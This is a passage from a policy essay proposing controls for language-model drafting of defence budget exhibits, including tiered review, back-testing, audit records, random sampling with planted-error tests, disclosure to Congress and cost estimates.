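Banks have long experience of checking statistical and economic models, and their rules on who should check a model, and when, would apply equally well to a language model. But a budget office can't copy a finished method from the banks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced a 2011 version, covers statistical or economic methods that produce estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. It excludes generative AI and agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", and it sets no enforceable standards. The regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of generative AI, according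 to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, a bank regulator unrelated to the Pentagon's comptroller.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has a voluntary framework for AI risk and a 2024 supplement on generative AI. The supplement recommends testing before use, tracking where content came from and disclosing incidents. Kane and Chaudhry noted that the institute's guidance on automated tests of language models was still a draft in August 2026.

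The table separates what other fields already do from what a budget office would have to add.

| Control | Who already does something like it | What would be new for budget exhibits |
|---|---|---|
| Check hardest where an error does most harm | Large banks | Levels of checking for each budget task |
| Leave arithmetic to ordinary software | Most offices with a spreadsheet | A ban on totals that a model has produced |
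| Tie figures to their sources | Auditors | Links down to the cell |
| Store the whole exchange with the model | Nobody, as a general rule | All of it |
| Name one accountable signer | Managers who approve cost estimates | The signer answers for the model's text |
| Rebuild a sample from the sources | Cost estimators, whose files should allow it | Somebody does it every year |
| Test before use and after changes | Large banks | Tests on budget documents |
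| Tell Congress what a model did | Nobody, as a general rule | All of it |
| Report errors found later | Auditors | A correction notice to the committees |

### Matching the check to the harm

Banks decide how closely to examine a model by its materiality, which depends on how much depends on the output and what the output is for. The radar is barely material by money alone but much more material by purpose, because Congress will rely on the exhibit. A budget office should therefore set the level of review mainly by purpose. If a model finds a rule, the analyst reads the rule itself. If a model summarises an exhibit for internal use, the analyst compares the figures and warnings with the original. If the text is going to Congress, someone traces every figure and factual claim to its source. A list of possible cuts needs the most care. A person ranks the programs before seeing the model's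 list, and the office reruns the model with the wording and order changed. These levels are a proposal that nobody has tested.

The bank guidance also covers risks that several models share. In the earlier example of a captain's agent that described new projects as continuing work, each of the 60 exhibits was minor, but the agent was important because they all depended on it. An office should keep a list of its agents, as banks do for their models, and check most closely any agent that many exhibits depend on.

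Simple spreadsheet arithmetic doesn't count as a model under the bank guidance. A budget office could apply the same distinction by having a language model write the sentences and ordinary software supply the numbers. The model's draft would contain a field name in place of "$40 million", and software would fill in the figure from the POM database. If the POM figure changes to $38 million, every sentence that uses the field changes too. Software can also check that the projects add up to the program element, and that the R-2 in millions matches the R-1 in thousands. This would remove most copying errors, though the model could still pick the wrong field.

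### Testing on budgets that are already settled

Banks generally validate a model before its first use, partly by back-testing, which compares its output with what happened. A budget office could use past justification books for this. It might test the model with 300 questions about the books for fiscal 2024 to 2027, including the kinds of problems that led ChatGPT to make mistakes in the Stevens experiment.

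Old budget books are an imperfect test because they're public, so a model may have been trained on them and could reproduce a figure without using the page. Staff can detect this by changing some numbers in the test copies. If they change the battle management program's $237.332 million to $241.918 million and the model still gives $237.332 million, its answer didn't come from the page.

The test also needs a human baseline. Kane and Chaudhry report that in 2024 evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps, the Pentagon's Maven system identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. That comparison is old and concerned targeting, but it gave commanders a usable number. No public test compares a language model with budget analysts in the same way.

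GAO's AI framework advises agencies to decide in advance how much change in performance they will accept. An office might reject any version that gets more than three of the 300 questions wrong, or that confuses thousands with millions even once. It would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. Kane and Chaudhry want this kind of retesting for military AI in general. For budget figures, it should take little work, because software can run the questions overnight and compare the answers with the key. A person would look only at the mismatches.

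Rankings are much harder to test. There is no answer key for whether the radar should have ranked above the drone-detection project, and past decisions can't serve as one because some of them were bad. Even a model whose rankings are stable and whose reasons satisfy experts could still rank the wrong program higher.

The 30-day target for adopting new models leaves little time for any of this. Under the bank guidance, a bank that urgently needs a model before anyone has validated it limits the model's use, watches it more closely and warns the people who rely on it. A budget office could similarly let staff use an untested version to look up rules, but not to work on exhibits until it passes testing.

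### What to store, with the radar as an example

Auditors may identify a document by its file number instead of keeping a copy, because anyone can fetch the document later. A model's answer may not exist anywhere else, so the office has to keep the text. Here is an invented record for the radar's R-2a:

| Item | Entry for the radar |
|---|---|
| Task | Draft the justification in the fiscal 2029 R-2a |
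| Model | Supplier, exact version and settings, 9 November 2027 |
| Instructions | The analyst's prompt and the agent's standing instructions, word for word |
| Retrieved passages | Engineers' note of 2 September, page 3; contractor's quote, pages 1 to 4 |
| Figure for 2029 | $40.0 million, from the POM export of 5 November, page 2, sheet "Sensors", cell F212, then-year dollars |
| Output | The model's full first draft |
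| Human edits | The analyst deleted a sentence about software testing and wrote a new one |
| Checks | A second analyst traced 36 items in three hours; software recalculated the totals |
| Signer | The branch chief, by name |

The record should identify the cell because one page can hold several figures for the same project. The office should also keep the original spreadsheet file, since a PDF would show auditors the result but not the formulas behind it. GAO's cost auditors ask for the estimating file in its original format, such as Excel, according to *Look at Recent GAO Audits* (Leotta, 2025).

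Software can save most of these items automatically. The analyst mainly has to record information from outside the system, such as a phone call with an engineer. The office can also use the saved edits to learn which mistakes each version of a model tends to make.

The scheme catches errors like the one in the deleted sentence. The model had written, "Testing showed that new software alone would not detect small drones," and cited page 3 of the engineers' note. The second analyst opened the note and found that the engineers had recommended testing new software before the Air Force signed a contract. Nobody had run that test. The first analyst then replaced the claim with a statement that the Air Force had not yet tested the software option. The radar may lose its funding as a result.

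Tracing exposed this gap only because the draft made a claim about software, which gave the second analyst something to trace.

The scheme would miss an error in the source itself. Suppose the contractor's quote left out the new power supply that the radar needs, which will cost another $6 million. The POM repeats the quote, the R-2a repeats the POM, and every link in the record is correct. An analyst who rebuilt the figure from the same quote would also get $40 million. An independent cost estimate might find the gap, but a project this small may never get one. In its cost guide, GAO asks programs to explain differences between planned and actual costs, so the omission should be found once the bills arrive, but Congress would already have voted by then.

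### A signer and a challenger

One named person should sign for the exhibit and be able to explain it. The signature alone isn't an independent check, because a branch chief who signs for a radar, for example, probably wants it funded. GAO's *Elements of Cost Estimate Documentation* lists management's approval memoranda among the papers in a cost file, and notes that "management" typically means whoever is requesting the funds.

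Banks rely on what their regulators call effective challenge, which requires reviewers who know the subject, are independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing to get something changed. A lieutenant who works for the branch chief may know the subject but lacks the independence and standing. An analyst from another program, backed by the comptroller's office, could have all three.

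A challenger could use an auditing procedure called referencing, in which an experienced auditor from outside the audit checks the facts, figures and dates, whether the evidence supports the findings, and whether the conclusions follow. GAO's *Report Content* recommends referencing but doesn't require it, even of auditors. DCAA's *CAM Chapter 10* (2025), which covers reports by the Pentagon's contract auditors, calls for no errors of arithmetic, fact, logic or reasoning.

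Rebuilding an exhibit from its sources, without looking at the draft, is a more thorough check than referencing. It takes about as long as preparing the original, so an office that produces 100 exhibits a year might rebuild five. It should choose some at random and some because a mistake in them would do the most damage.

### Why 299 clean items are not quite enough

After the ordinary checks, the office will want to know how many errors remain. Assume its 100 exhibits contain 3,600 figures and factual claims, or 36 each. Somebody picks items at random and traces each one again. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n items is:

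chance of a clean sample = (1 − p)ⁿ

The office wants a sample large enough that, with an error rate of 1 per cent or more, a clean result would come up less than 5 per cent of the time:

0.99ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The smallest sample that meets this condition is 299 items. If all 299 are right, the office can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. This means that an office with an error rate of 1 per cent or more would get a sample with no errors less than 5 per cent of the time, not that there is a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below 1 per cent. At five minutes an item, the check takes about 25 hours.

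If the sample contains one error, the office can no longer claim an error rate below 1 per cent. It would have needed a sample of 473 items to allow for one error and still make that claim. It can't keep adding items after a bad result until the error rate is low enough, because the calculation assumes that it fixed the sample size beforehand.

Reviewers also have to pick the figures individually rather than by table. Checking all 20 figures in each of 15 tables would be quicker and would also cover 300 figures, but it gives weaker evidence if the model misreads whole tables. If the model has misread 1 per cent of the tables, a sample of 15 will contain no misread table 86 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86).

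Even a proper random sample is likely to miss a single serious error. An error rate just under 1 per cent could still leave about 35 wrong items among the 3,600. If one of them is a false claim that a test took place, the sample has about a one-in-twelve chance of including it (299 / 3,600 ≈ 0.083), the same chance as for a wrong page number.

So the office also needs targeted checks. A second person should check every total, every amount that changed sharply from last year, every statement that a test succeeded, and every label that decides whether a project is a new start. The office should count these results separately, because it chose the items for being risky or important, and adding them to the random sample would distort the estimate. The Yellow Book has a similar rule for auditors, who should explain how they drew a sample and whether its results apply to the items they didn't examine.

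### Planted errors

The figure of 299 holds only if whoever traces the items notices every mistake. An office can measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch by having someone outside the review team put 20 known ones into copies of several exhibits and keep a list. The reviewers know that this happens a few times a year but not when. Airport security services similarly project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens.

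If the reviewers catch 16 of the 20, their estimated catch rate is 80 per cent. With so few planted errors the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent, so the office should combine the results of several rounds. The catch rate corrects the result from the random sample:

highest plausible error rate = 1% / 0.8 = 1.25%

If reviewers caught just 44 per cent of errors, as the experts who checked ratings of teaching videos did, they could claim only that the error rate was no higher than about 2.3 per cent.

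The same test gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If the reviewers also found eight real errors in those exhibits, there were probably about ten in total (8 / 0.8), so about two remain.

All this depends on planted errors being about as hard to spot as real ones. A misspelled "radar" is too easy to be a useful test. Better choices are an amount from the neighbouring column, a request described as money that Congress has approved, and a missing warning about the chip that nobody has made. The office should plant many omissions, since every AI reviewer in the psychology-paper test missed the same seven. It must also keep the planted copies apart from the live files, or it may send Congress an error it planted.

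### Telling Congress

No general rule appears to require the Pentagon to tell Congress when a model was used to prepare an exhibit, so this part of the scheme is a proposal. The exhibit should state what the model did, because a label that reads "AI-assisted" would soon appear on everything and be of no use to an aide. For the radar it might read: "A language model drafted the justification from program notes. Staff traced every figure. No model ranked this project." Spell-checking and rule look-ups wouldn't need a mention.

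If a model ranked programs to help choose which would lose money, the committee should also learn how many programs the model compared, which criteria the staff gave it and whether the order changed when they reworded the request. The office could disclose all of this without handing over its prompts.

One objection to labelling is that honest offices would suffer. If aides distrust labelled exhibits, staff will stop disclosing that they used a model. A compulsory field on every exhibit, with "none" as an option, would help because an analyst who hid a model's drafting would have to make a false statement to Congress under a named person's signature, rather than just leave the model unmentioned. Wilcox and Pfaff needed only one sentence to disclose Gemini's part in their abstract.

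Congress should also hear about errors found later. Auditing has a precedent for this. GAO's *Reporting Standards for Performance Audits* notes that the Yellow Book's reporting requirements cover what to do when an auditor discovers, after a report's release, that its evidence was insufficient. A budget office could send the committees the incorrect statement, the correction and the cause. It should report any error that affects an amount or a reason for funding at once, and put minor errors, such as wrong page numbers, in a periodic list. If an agent caused the error, staff could use the stored records to find every other exhibit the agent had worked on.

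### What the checking costs

No published study appears to measure how much staff time such a scheme would take in a budget office or how many errors it would prevent. The rough calculation below shows which tasks would take significant time. The hours are assumptions for an office that produces 100 exhibits a year.

| Work | Hours a year by hand | Hours a year with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting (20 hours each by hand, 4 with a model) | 2,000 | 400 |
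| Tracing 36 items in each exhibit | 0 | 300 |
| Completing the records | 0 | 50 |
| Checking 299 random items | 0 | 25 |
| Rebuilding five exhibits | 0 | 100 |
| Planted-error tests | 0 | 40 |
| Testing new model versions | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 2,000 | 975 |

On these numbers, the office saves about half its time. This somewhat understates the saving, because staff drafts also need checking and the middle column includes no hours for it.

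The result depends mostly on how long it takes to trace an item. If tracing takes 15 minutes instead of five, the total with a model rises to 1,625 hours. At 20 minutes it reaches 1,950 hours, and using the model saves almost no time. Good links to the source cell are therefore worthwhile even if speed is the only concern.

An office saves 12.5 hours on each exhibit after tracing and record-keeping, but the last four controls in the table take 225 hours regardless of the number of exhibits. A small office with fewer than 18 exhibits would therefore lose time. The obvious remedy is for the comptroller to run the model tests and the planted-error tests once for all offices.

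In its AI framework, GAO tells auditors to examine how work is divided between people and an AI system, and tells agencies to consider when they would retire the system. A budget office should set its criteria for retiring a model before it starts using one. If checking the model's drafts of one kind of exhibit takes more hours than the model saves for two budget cycles in a row, staff should go back to writing that kind of exhibit themselves.

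### Logs that nobody can use

Record-keeping rules often fail in practice. Leotta (2019), in *GAO Updated New and Coming Best Practice Guides*, reported that programs often didn't document their cost estimates well enough for an outside analyst to replicate them, even though GAO had published its guide ten years earlier. Leotta suggested that many program offices lacked basics such as a central estimating staff, a policy or a database. A rule that analysts must save their prompts could fail in the same way, producing thousands of files that pass inspection but don't explain how the analysts reached their figures.

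Automatic capture would help because it doesn't rely on a busy analyst remembering to save records. A better safeguard is to use the records regularly. When the second analyst rebuilds five exhibits a year, she should first try to do it from the stored record alone. If she can't find the source of the radar's $40 million there, the office will know its logs are inadequate while it can still fix them.

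Supporters of fast adoption may call the whole scheme another barrier, and the Barrier Removal Board could waive much of it. Kane and Chaudhry argue that testing speeds adoption up, because people won't rely on a tool whose failures nobody has studied. That seems right for commanders, who can see when a system fails, but less certain for budget staff, who may never learn that a figure was wrong and so have no obvious reason to stop trusting the tool.

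Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer. Restricting who can read the prompts protects frank advice, but storing many of them together creates a new security risk. CDAO listed "classification by aggregation" among its concerns about generative AI, meaning that individually harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined. One prompt about the radar's blind spots may be unclassified, but a searchable archive of every weakness analysts have typed in about every air-defence programme would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service.

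The office can reduce the risk by keeping each program's records separately, logging who opens them, and deleting them on a fixed date after auditors finish reviewing that year's funds. Records that draw on secret sources would stay on the secret network, with a reference number in the unclassified file so that a cleared auditor could find them. Separate archives make it harder to trace one agent's mistake across 60 exhibits. A central index of only the exhibit number, model version and agent's name would restore most of that ability without collecting the prompts in one place.
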